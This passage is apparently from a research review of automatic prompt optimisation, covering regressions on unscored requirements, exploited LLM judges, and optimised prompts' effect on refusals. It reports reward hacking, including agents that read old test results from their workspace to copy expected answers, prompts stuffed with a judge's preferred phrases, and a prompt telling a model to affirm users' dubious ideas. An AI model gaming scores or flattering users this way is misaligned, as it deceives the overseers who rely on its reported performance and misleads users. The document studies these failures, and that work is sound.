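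Han and Kim did not test whether the reasoning itself raised accuracy, but other experiments make this likely. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems was about 60% when it reasoned freely and 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it filled in the arguments without reasoning first. The JSON syntax alone is a less convincing explanation. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking for JSON lowered the accuracy of most open-weight models they tested, by 9 points for Qwen3 8B on competition mathematics, but Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy on any of their three reasoning tasks. Han and Kim's JSON had to contain exactly the prescribed keys, which left Haiku no obvious place to reason.

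Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating working out the answer from formatting it. The model either answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second call, or used hidden reasoning, which the provider keeps apart from the visible reply. Either method would keep the prose out of the refund system's parser, but hidden reasoning can still exhaust the output limit.

A different optimiser, used with different models, has produced the same kind of prompt. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite a prompt for GPT-4.1 mini on IFBench, whose tasks set constraints on the output. The scorer checked only the text after a final marker. The new prompt instructed the model to write out its working first and stated that only the part after the marker would count. The model then met all the constraints on 28 of 42 test items, up from 18.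 Twelve items that had failed now passed, and two that had passed now failed. Visible working does not lower the score when the scorer ignores it, so an optimiser can be expected to find prompts that ask for it.

Han and Kim's reassuring result rests on one task model. They planned a replication with an open-weight model but did not run it. Each search was small, with between one and ten distinct prompts per run, and GEPA's own experiments used about eight times as many calls on average. With three runs per optimiser and task, the study could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more, so it could easily have missed a real loss of five points. The rerun at 1,024 tokens was added after the fact and had no significance tests. The citation check was lenient, because a reply that cited an irrelevant paragraph passed as long as its title occurred in the input.

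### What a reader of the prompt would notice

The fourth hypothesis failed. Han and Kim checked 63 cases, covering four requirements in each of nine optimised HotpotQA prompts and three in each of nine SQuAD prompts. The requirement's key phrase was still in the prompt in 61 cases, but 27 of those showed regression.

Han and Kim offer no tested explanation for why the sentence about JSON stayed in the prompt, but it may have stayed because keeping it did not lower the score. The tolerant scorer accepted prose before the JSON object, so a prompt could contain both the old rule and new advice that led the model to break it.

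A reviewer who only checks that the four rules are in the new prompt would therefore approve it. A more careful reviewer would also look for new sentences that conflict with the old rules, such as an instruction to examine each paragraph step by step, but could not tell from the text whether the reasoning will fit into 200 tokens. Checking that requires a test run with the product's actual parser and output limit.

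Han and Kim's check only searched for a phrase, so it would also miss a rule whose wording had changed. In an example from *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), TextGrad changed a requirement for at least 50 sentences to one for exactly 65. A 65-sentence reply satisfies the original rule and passes the test, but users now get 65 sentences whether or not the subject needs them.

Optimisation also lengthens prompts, which makes them harder to read carefully. On 148 instruction-following prompts, TextGrad's versions were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals. Singhal and colleagues' own optimiser, PrefPO, produced prompts 4.7 times as long, or 2.2 times when they told it to make minimal changes. These shorter prompts were easier to review, but only 75.7% of them passed all 20 test runs, compared with 82.4% for ordinary PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad.

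### Two gates that fell short

Han and Kim also tried two simple gates, one after the search and one inside it.

The selection gate took the three best prompts from each finished run and tested them again on the validation questions plus 50 unanswerable ones. It rejected any prompt with a net regression above zero on any unscored requirement, and kept the initial prompt if none passed. On HotpotQA, all 21 optimised candidates failed, so the gate prevented the new violations but lost the entire gain in accuracy. On SQuAD 2.0, it kept the initial prompt in four of nine runs, and average exact match ranged from 49.7% to 61.2%, compared with 72.0% to 78.0% without the gate.

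I would not call the HotpotQA rejections mistakes.

With a 200-token output limit, the prompts did lose a large share of their replies. But fixing this required a higher limit, and the gate could only accept or reject the prompt text. On SQuAD 2.0, where every reply had usable JSON, the problem was the gate's zero tolerance. With 150 to 200 validation items, a single item changing from pass to fail by chance could cause the gate to reject a good prompt. In three HotpotQA runs, even the initial prompt failed by one or two items when the gate compared it with its own earlier results.

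The in-loop gate changed the score during the search. Any reply that broke an applicable requirement got zero, and the proposer received a note on the violation. This helped GEPA and TextGrad obey the format rule, at a price:

| HotpotQA, 200-token limit | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid JSON, no gate | 19.2% | 32.7% | 63.6% |
| Strictly valid JSON, in-loop gate | 73.7% | 9.5% | 78.4% |
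| Exact match, no gate | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, in-loop gate | 47.4% | 18.6% | 37.7% |

For GEPA and TextGrad, new violations fell by 28% to 69% depending on the requirement, mostly less than the 50% reduction the third hypothesis required. One TextGrad run nearly met the hypothesis, removing more than 90% of new violations and gaining 1.7 points of exact match, but the confidence interval included a loss of up to 1.3 points, slightly more than the permitted loss. Even with a higher output limit of 1,024 tokens, the gated prompts trailed the ungated ones by 7 points with GEPA and 12 with TextGrad, and they produced visible reasoning less often.

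MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs, and Han and Kim did not establish why. Because of the code fences, the initial prompt scored about 5% on HotpotQA under the gate and zero on SQuAD 2.0. The gate penalised a harmless fence as heavily as a missing answer. If a team's parser strips code fences, its format check should allow them.

A milder approach is to show the optimiser which cases its last edit fixed or broke. Mitra and Mahmud tried this on a legal task, deciding whether a statement is hearsay. Even the scored answers were unstable on this task. One optimised prompt fixed seven test answers but broke six others, raising the number correct from 35 to 36 of 49. When GPT-5, the optimiser, received a list of fixed and broken cases, an average of 3.1 of 25 training cases changed outcome per round, compared with 5.2 without the list. The list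 made the edits less disruptive, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without it.

### Scoring several requirements at once

The in-loop gate combines all the requirements into one pass-or-fail score, but other methods keep them separate. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) extended TextGrad to a judge that rates summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured how closely the judge's ranking of summaries matched human experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

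They tried five ways of dividing the work, each with and without a validation check. In six of these ten configurations, twelve steps of optimisation never produced a better prompt than the initial one, which simply asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Optimising each criterion in its own prompt improved on the initial prompt in both configurations, by up to 0.031. Of the eight configurations that put all four criteria in one prompt, only two improved, by 0.012 or less.

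Darshan and Divekar found that criticism became vague when one model call had to criticise the prompt on all four criteria together: a judge's rating of how well it focused on a single criterion dropped from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Good instructions also interfered with one another. When the best instruction for each criterion was combined in one prompt, agreement with the experts was 0.220, compared with 0.305 for the separately optimised prompts and 0.284 for the initial one. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four, and they suspect that the long instruction crowded out the short one.

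These failures may be due in large part to the models used. The judge in the main experiment was Qwen3 8B, a small model. With DeepSeek v4 models, every configuration improved on its initial prompt. Separate prompts gained the most, but they started lower and finished at 0.403, slightly below the joint prompts' 0.409 to 0.429. The criticism was about as vague as before, so vague criticism alone does not stop a joint prompt from improving.

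None of this makes a requirement binding. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, do so by treating the choice of prompt as a constrained problem:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} A(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(p) \ge \tau$$

Here *A* is the average of the target metric, *B* the average score on the requirement and τ the lowest acceptable value of *B*. Their method tests each prompt in a pool on a few cases and ranks those that seem to meet the threshold above those that do not. It then drops the lowest-ranked prompts and uses the remaining tests on the others. On summaries with a brevity requirement, it reached more than 80% of the best permissible prompt's score in one setting and more than 90% in another. Spreading the same number of tests evenly across the pool reached 20% to 50%.

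The experiments used two small models, and Li and colleagues tolerated prompts that missed the threshold by up to a tenth. The method also chooses from a fixed pool, so it works only if someone has already written a prompt that meets the requirement. The threshold applies to an average, so a prompt that keeps the refund assistant within its $100 limit in 99% of cases would satisfy τ = 0.99, even though the assistant would promise too much in the other 1%.

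When requirements allow a trade-off, a developer may prefer to see the options. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) optimises accuracy together with the cost of running the prompt, including the tokens the model writes. It produces a set of prompts ranging from cheap to accurate, and the most accurate ones were competitive with those from ordinary optimisers. A cost measure like this would have detected the longer replies in Han and Kim's study, but would not have checked their format. Such a search needs enough candidates. In *MAGE* (2026), three new prompts per round differed too little in accuracy to reveal useful trade-offs, but five were enough. Han and Kim's small searches and simple gates are therefore a poor guide to what these methods could achieve.

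### General advice added by hand

Requirements can also suffer when a person adds sensible-sounding advice to a prompt. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested such additions on two small open models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check:

| Task | Model | Initial prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt | Advice written to avoid conflicts |
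|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data as strict JSON | Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answering from documents with citations | Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With the generic rules, Qwen rose from 4 to 22 on data extraction but fell from 26 to 9 on cited answers. A company that shared one set of rules between two such products, and tested them only on extraction, would have adopted them without seeing the drop in cited answers. The advice in the last column included an explicit instruction to respect JSON-only and source-only rules, but both models still did worse on cited answers than with the initial prompt.

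Qwen's fall to 9 is far too large to be chance, but Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could be. Commey wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks, and ran each case once. The citation checks look for markers and expected words, so they cannot show whether a source supports the claim. Even so, the result is a reason not to generalise Han and Kim's finding too broadly. Commey allowed 1,024 tokens per reply, so truncation is an unlikely explanation. A small model may stop following a citation rule when other instructions surround it, although Haiku 4.5 did not.

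### Inputs unlike the training cases

An optimised prompt may also fit its training inputs too closely. In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered test inputs in nine ways, including typos, synonyms and changed sentence structure, and compared prompts on GPT-3.5. On altered inputs from six classification datasets, hand-written prompts averaged 72.9%, while prompts from EvoPrompt, an early optimiser that evolves new prompts from old ones, averaged 50.4%.

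Typos cannot explain all of that gap. On one dataset with six categories, EvoPrompt's prompt scored 1.5%, where random guessing would score about 17%. Shi and colleagues blame defects in the prompts themselves. EvoPrompt did better than the hand-written prompts at summarising and simplifying altered texts. Adding altered inputs to the training data improved simplification, worsened summarisation and left classification at 72.3%. Shi and colleagues' own method, which shows the optimiser how the altered inputs differ from the originals, reached 73.2% on classification, hardly more than the hand-written prompts.

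GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Shi and colleagues did not test GEPA, MIPROv2 or TextGrad. Han and Kim more recently tested those three on unanswerable questions, which none of the optimisers had seen in training. With the optimised prompts and 1,024 tokens available, Haiku abstained on 88% to 90% of these questions, about as often as with the initial prompt.

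## When the score rises, has the system improved?

The target metric in Han and Kim's experiments was sound because an answer either matched the reference or did not. The risk came from the rules that exact match did not check. Many products have no reference answers, so their developers rely on a judge, a scoring script or labels from old records, all of which are sometimes wrong. If an error raises a prompt's score, the optimiser keeps that prompt.

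Suppose the shop has a judge rate how well each reply explains the refund decision. If the rating doesn't depend on the refund amount, a prompt that drops the $100 limit loses no points. The judge might also give high marks to any reply containing "in accordance with our policy", in which case a prompt that adds the phrase everywhere scores higher even though its explanations are no better. This second error, measuring explanations wrongly, is harder to notice than omitting a rule, because the developers already have a score for explanation quality and can see it rising.

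Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flawed score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to compressing an aim with many parts into one score, which leads optimisation to favour outputs that the score overrates.

### Failures in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation for contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality ratings. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one proprietary family. Outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers because the systems run on internal infrastructure that Wahi cannot release. The results are therefore evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

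In the compliance suites, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke policy, quote the offending text and explain the problem. The judge that compared this explanation with a human reviewer's was too literal. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both found that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor did not control the revenue, while the reviewer's was that this was the wrong type of contract. The judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing.

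The optimiser found this weakness without any hint. It wrote a prompt that made the agent start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Some of the explanations may already have been right before the prompt changed, in which case the first score was too low.

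A second failure began in the harness. An optimiser was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated qualities of code from 1 to 5, to reduce the average difference between its ratings and those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge then replied in prose without any ratings. The harness could not parse this reply and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average difference fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection step promoted the prompt with the missing guide as the best candidate.

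Giving every program the same score can produce a lower average error than a real judge does, because human ratings cluster around the middle. If experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.25. Rating every program 3 gives an average error of 0.5. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the gutted prompt, although a table in the same paper includes the incident among the automatic rejections.

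Harness errors can also make a good prompt fail evaluation. One rewritten prompt specified a list of findings instead of a JSON object. The agent's classifications were correct, but the scoring script crashed because it could not read a list.

The third failure came from wrong labels. An import script converted reviewers' decisions into labels by looking for a particular string. Where the string was missing, the script labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the label made this look like a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This raised the score but made the agent worse. The same happened in the invented $900 laptop case, although its label was not wrong.

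In the fourth case, agents could read files in a workspace that still held the results of earlier tests. They listed the directory, opened the results and copied the expected answer word for word. On one contract suite they scored 47 out of 47. Without file access or the old results, the same agent scored 32 out of 47, or 68.1%. Agents with access to the files also scored 100% on five other suites, where clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

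Wahi discovered the copying through a badly written test case that required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sound analysis produces that answer, so an agent could score at most 46 without copying, and the perfect score revealed the problem. Wahi now adds such canary cases deliberately. On the smallest suite, which had nine cases, the score without copying was already eight, so a perfect score would have looked like ordinary progress if there had been no canary case.

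### Trying to repair the judge

The fifth failure arose when Wahi tuned the code-quality judge itself. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference for 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%). With the same prompt, they matched for 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%), which implies only 16 matches among the 39 directories outside the tuning subset (41%).

Overfitting is the natural explanation for the drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. Differences between the model's ratings and the engineers' may therefore account for part of the drop.

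Before that, the judge had been consistently too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released memory and would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave the same service 1. In another program, the judge described code as defensive even though it silently discarded every error. The judge had identified the relevant lines but rated them wrongly, so telling it to pay closer attention was unlikely to help.

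Wahi spent four rounds on stricter definitions, caps on scores and verification steps. The number of exact matches stayed between 23 and 25 out of 54, no better than the 25 at the start. In a further round, Wahi left the scoring guide alone and required the judge to write its reasons before its rating, which raised the number to 28. Wahi concludes that constraining the order of the output works better than giving the judge advice. This is plausible, because a model that gives its rating first can only justify it afterwards. But the evidence is thin, because 28 is three more than the original prompt achieved and Wahi ran each prompt once.

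Testing on new cases does not always reveal that a prompt exploits its judge. The preamble that got favourable verdicts from Wahi's compliance judge would work just as well on contracts the optimiser had never seen. A different judge or a human reader is more likely to expose the problem. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that optimised prompts reflect the character of the judge that scores them. Prompts tuned to a lenient judge did better with a strict judge than prompts tuned to a strict judge did with a lenient one. Sometimes they even beat prompts tuned directly to the strict judge.

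A judge's agreement with people can also decline over time. *PromptOps* (2026) treats this drift as a maintenance problem and shows that repeatedly optimising the judge's prompt can restore its performance. No single optimiser or update schedule worked best everywhere. Until someone recalibrates the judge, a product's score may move even though the product has not changed.

### Prompts stricter than the task

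A prompt can also raise a score by demanding more than the task requires, as when TextGrad changed "at least 50 sentences" to exactly 65. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking when the extra restrictions concern the form of the output and make the output more likely to pass the check. In such cases the check is correct, but the restrictions harm something it doesn't measure.

In another example, the task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop. The only requirement was that the last line be a fixed question, but TextGrad's 4,002-character prompt also banned apostrophes, contractions and accented letters throughout the poem. The prompts from two versions of PrefPO were 350 and 302 characters long and passed just as reliably.

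To measure how common this is, Singhal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare prompts with the criteria for each task. It judged every prompt three times, and the majority verdict counted. Repetition in the table below is the increase in the share of repeated three-word sequences compared with the original prompt:

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Increase in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched originals | 12.8% | – |
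| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 1.2 points |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.4 points |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 11.7 points |

The originals cannot have been written to exploit the optimiser's score, so their 12.8% rate reflects harmless instructions that the judge flagged. One original, for example, asked for startup ideas for developing regions and added that the reply should be in English. The judge flagged the language instruction because no criterion mentioned language. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates.

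Singhal and colleagues work at Distyl AI and built PrefPO, the optimiser that did better. GPT-4.1 gave the hacking verdicts, and no human checked them. It also wrote the first variant in each PrefPO run, so it was partly judging text derived from its own. Sixteen of the researchers' colleagues rated the general quality of a sample of prompts and preferred PrefPO's, by 3.53 to 2.60 out of 6, but agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The gap between 86% and 37% is still large, but it only compares PrefPO with TextGrad, because the comparison did not include GEPA or MIPROv2.

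On a separate set of reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO. Much of the repetition probably comes from MIPROv2's worked examples. TextGrad's prompts on the same tasks reached about 10,000 characters.

### A false instruction that raised accuracy

An instruction can be untrue and still improve the score. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for puzzles in which people accuse one another of lying. The model had to work out whether each of three people was telling the truth. "Unknown" was sometimes the correct answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it far too often.

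One of the best prompts falsely stated that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". Melcer and colleagues tested each of the prompt's eight sections by removing it and by using it alone. The section containing this claim had a clear effect on accuracy.

The claim that truth-telling puzzles always have definite solutions was traced to a mistake by a second model, which criticised Sonnet's answers without seeing the correct ones. In one puzzle, Sonnet had answered "unknown" when asked whether each of three people was telling the truth. The critic insisted that all three were, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The next model generalised from this criticism, and the claim entered the prompt. When the feedback contained the correct answers, the optimiser usually wrote milder advice, such as to try several approaches before answering "unknown". This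 advice was true, but Sonnet often failed to follow it fully and scored lower than it did with the false claim.

The metric had counted correctly, so accuracy on the test did rise. The gain depended on how rarely "unknown" was the right answer. For the refund assistant, the equivalent is a prompt that says every case is covered by the policy. Take 100 invented cases, of which the policy covers 90:

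| | Covered cases answered correctly | Uncovered cases answered correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 80 |
| Prompt with the false claim | 85 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 85 |

With the new prompt, the total rises by five, but the assistant never follows rule 3. If half of next month's customers ask about uncovered cases, the new prompt's accuracy will fall to about 47%, compared with about 89% for the original.

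Melcer and colleagues also trained prompts on deliberately wrong answers and usually found no significant loss of accuracy. That seems to conflict with Wahi's deleted tax rules, but the starting prompts were different. Theirs were one-line instructions such as "Answer the given multiple choice question", which contained no detailed rules to delete. They believe optimisation mostly taught the model general habits, such as reasoning step by step, that do not depend on individual answers. Wahi's prompt already contained specific rules, and the faulty import script always erred in the same direction, which gave the optimiser a consistent error to learn.

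### The gap between the score and the aim

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes these failures mathematically. Let ρ(*x*, *y*) be the intended reward: how good output *y* really is for input *x*. The proxy reward is the score that stands in for it, which is the target metric μ(*x*, *y*). For a prompt *p*, define the averages of both and the gap between them:

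$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(p) = \mathbb{E}[\mu(x,y)], \qquad g(p) = \hat{J}(p) - J(p)$$

Comparing *p* with the initial prompt *p*₀ splits any rise in the score into two parts:

$$\hat{J}(p) - \hat{J}(p_0) = \underbrace{J(p) - J(p_0)}_{\text{real improvement}} + \underbrace{g(p) - g(p_0)}_{\text{change in the gap}}$$

The developer sees only the left-hand side. In the tax case, real performance fell, but the gap grew by more than that fall, so the score rose. The intended reward is an idealisation, because any expert review or independent test that developers use to estimate it has its own errors.

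A judge that overrates every output by the same amount does not harm the search, because it does not change which prompt scores highest. The code-quality judge was a problem because it overrated neat-looking code with serious defects more than other code.

How much the gap can change depends on how much the system's behaviour changes. Wahi measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two prompts produce the same distribution of outputs and grows as the distributions move apart:

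$$d(p, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y P_c(y \mid p, x)\, \ln \frac{P_c(y \mid p, x)}{P_c(y \mid p_0, x)}$$

If the metric's error, μ − ρ, always lies within an interval of width *M*, then

$$|g(p) - g(p_0)| \le M \sqrt{\frac{d(p, p_0)}{2}}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The gap is the average of the error μ − ρ. The change in the gap is therefore the difference between the average error under the new distribution of outputs and under the old one.
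2. When a quantity varies within a range of width *M*, its averages under two distributions can differ by at most *M* times the total variation distance. This is the largest difference in the probability that the distributions assign to any set of outcomes.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation distance to the square root of *d*/2.

The bound is correct, but it can guarantee improvement only when *d* is very small. Suppose both rewards are 0 or 1, so the error ranges from −1 to 1 and *M* = 2. In the first invented round with GEPA, the refund assistant's validation score rose from 36 to 40 out of 50, or 8 percentage points. Leaving sampling error aside, we can be sure that some of this gain was real only if the bound on the gap is below 0.08, which requires *d* < 0.0032. Changing the odds of a single choice from 50:50 to 54:46 is enough to reach that limit.

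Even a harmless edit can exceed it. If a fifth of the old replies began with a greeting and none of the new ones do, the divergence is at least ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. The bound then allows the gap to change by up to 67 points, though the actual change may be smaller. Developers who use a hosted model may also be unable to calculate *d*, because this requires the probabilities of whole outputs.

### Larger changes are not always worse

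The bound limits how bad a change can be, but does not imply that larger changes are more harmful. Wahi proves this with a system that has only three possible outputs. All three are worthless, so the intended reward is always 0, but the metric wrongly gives output 2 a score of 1. The gap therefore equals the probability of output 2:

| Distribution | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Divergence from initial | Gap |
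|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The divergence of A is about 21 times that of B. Yet A reduces the gap, because it moves probability away from the overrated output, while B increases the gap. With *M* = 1, the bound limits the size of the change to 0.374 for A and 0.082 for B. The actual changes, −0.183 and +0.067, are within those limits.

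The intended reward is constant in this example, but Wahi also calculates a case with five outputs in which it falls. Half the time, the system initially produces a worthless output that the metric scores at 0.9. A restricted form of optimisation, which Wahi uses as a simple stand-in for prompting, makes this output more common. The average score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, while the intended reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The overrated output was already common, so the score could rise without any unusual behaviour emerging.

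These are calculations on invented distributions, so they say nothing about how often real prompts behave this way.

### Few edits do not mean little change

Developers often limit the length of the prompt or the number of edits per round to try to control an optimiser. This makes each change easier to review, but it does not limit *d*. A short sentence can alter every reply, one edit can replace a whole block of text, and small edits can still accumulate across rounds.

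Agrawal and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by running GEPA in reverse, to search for additions that lowered accuracy. The additions could include trivia and strict formatting demands, but could not contradict the task or remove information needed to solve it. One instruction, placed before every problem, reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%, even though the task description and required answer format remained in place.

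A similar drop occurred by accident in Wahi's production system, which normally allowed at most two changes to the instructions per round. One proposal stayed within this limit and passed a model's review, but lowered a test suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Even the position of a rule can matter. Four of Wahi's test cases timed out because the agent kept trying to read files but had no file tools. An instruction not to do so, added below an existing order to read a reference file, fixed two of them. Wahi then moved the instruction above that order and stated that it took priority, which fixed all four. The two versions had nearly the same content, so a limit on words or edits would have constrained them about equally.

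With some other methods, capping a number does limit how far a system's behaviour can change. If a system generates *n* replies and returns the one with the highest score, the KL divergence of its output from the original distribution is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 for four replies. No comparable formula limits how much behaviour can change after a given number of prompt edits.

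### What people can learn from reading the prompt

Reinforcement learning can exploit a flawed score too, but it stores what it learns in the model's weights, and comparing billions of numbers reveals little about what changed. A prompt optimiser writes in ordinary language, so developers can compare the old and new versions line by line and ask a specialist about a doubtful rule. If something goes wrong, they can restore the old prompt, though anyone who holds a model's weights can also restore an earlier copy. Being able to read the changes is the best argument for optimising text when both methods would do the job.

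In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) tested the advantage on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, simulated users brought up dubious ideas, and the score rewarded agreement with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. GEPA's prompt explicitly told the model to look through the user's history, debunk the idea if the user was sceptical, and otherwise treat it as "objectively true".

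Across the three tasks, most prompts that produced frequent reward hacking described it openly. Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Removing the instructions that caused the hacking is also much simpler than retraining a model. When another language model deleted them from the prompts, hacking fell and performance on the real task generally improved.

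Reading the finished prompts can also reveal what an optimiser has found without being given it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the agents had no access to the label that marked something as unsafe, and GEPA's feedback didn't include it, but the finished prompts showed that GEPA had found other signals that predicted it.

Biddulph and colleagues also found three limits. If a model already exploits the score before optimisation, the new prompt need not mention the exploit. After the main description of the hack was removed, the remaining text sometimes still caused some hacking. In two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, so a team that wants the highest score may still choose reinforcement learning even though it is less readable.

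Some failures are also easier for a reader to notice than others. Comparing versions would have exposed three of the five failures in Wahi's production system: the preamble full of stock phrases, the placeholder and the missing tax rules. The copied answers may have left no trace in the prompt, because the fault was in the workspace. No one could have told from the judge's instructions that they suited 15 directories much better than the other 39.

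Some visible changes look reasonable. A reviewer who had never checked the puzzles would have no reason to doubt that they always have definite answers. Wahi gives the example of a contract prompt that sets a maximum term. The rule will hold for new contracts if the number comes from a professional standard, but it may not if the optimiser inferred the number from three failed test cases. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know where the number came from, and the prompt may not include that information.

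## Can optimising a prompt weaken refusals and other safety behaviour?

Models refuse harmful requests mainly because their developers trained them to. A prompt optimiser cannot undo that training because it doesn't change the model's weights. But a prompt's wording affects how readily a model refuses, so a rewrite could weaken refusals that no rule in the prompt mentions. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant to help fake a photo of a broken kettle, or to give out another customer's address. None of the shop's four rules covers these requests, so the assistant probably refuses because of its training, and the shop may never have tested whether it does.

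The risk depends on the feedback the optimiser receives. The scores may be genuine but measure only performance on a harmless task, someone may have tampered with them, or they may include a measure of safety.

### Why a higher refusal rate can mislead

If a new prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these explanations. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *FA* (false alarms) the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

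$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.84) ≈ 1 and *z*(0.16) ≈ −1. The discriminability *d′* measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The response criterion *k* measures how reluctant the model is to refuse, so a lower *k* means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

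Here are three invented prompts, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Discriminability *d′* | Criterion *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 69 | 7 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| A | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| B | 84 | 7 | 2.47 | 0.24 |

Prompt A refuses 15 more harmful requests than the old prompt, but it also refuses 9 more harmless ones, so its discriminability is almost unchanged. Prompt B refuses as many harmful requests as A without refusing any more harmless ones than the old prompt. A and B would score the same on a test that contained only harmful requests, but A would perform much worse in real traffic. On a day with 10 harmful and 990 harmless messages, A would refuse one or two more harmful messages than the old prompt and about 89 more harmless ones.

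In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification, with three levels of detail for each. They tested ten open-weight models on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. To save money, they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests.

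All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritised refusing (average criterion 0.30) than when it prioritised answering (0.55). At a discriminability of 2.4, which is close to the average, that difference means refusing 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. The prompt's priority accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in discriminability. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more, without reliably improving discriminability. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) likewise found that prompts stressing safety increased refusals of harmless requests.

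One weakness of the analysis is that it counts every reply other than a refusal as a failure to refuse. If a prompt leads the model to answer a harmful request with a clarifying question, measured discriminability falls even though the model has not helped. The grading is also rough. A small Llama model labelled the replies, and a human who checked 105 labels for the three commercial models agreed with 72. The main results held when all 13 models were compared on the same 28 requests, though only 8 of those were harmful.

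### Honest feedback on a harmless task

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote their prompts by hand, so their study shows that wording can change refusals but does not test whether optimisers change them. No published experiment appears to have optimised a prompt for a harmless task with honest feedback and measured refusals of harmful requests before and after. There is also little direct evidence on honesty and privacy. GEPA raised scores on a benchmark about protecting private data, but the metric it optimised rewarded privacy.

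Han and Kim's optimised prompts barely changed how often the model abstained on unanswerable questions, once replies were no longer cut off. This is the nearest evidence on honesty, and it is reassuring, but a model that admits it lacks information will not necessarily refuse to help with a crime.

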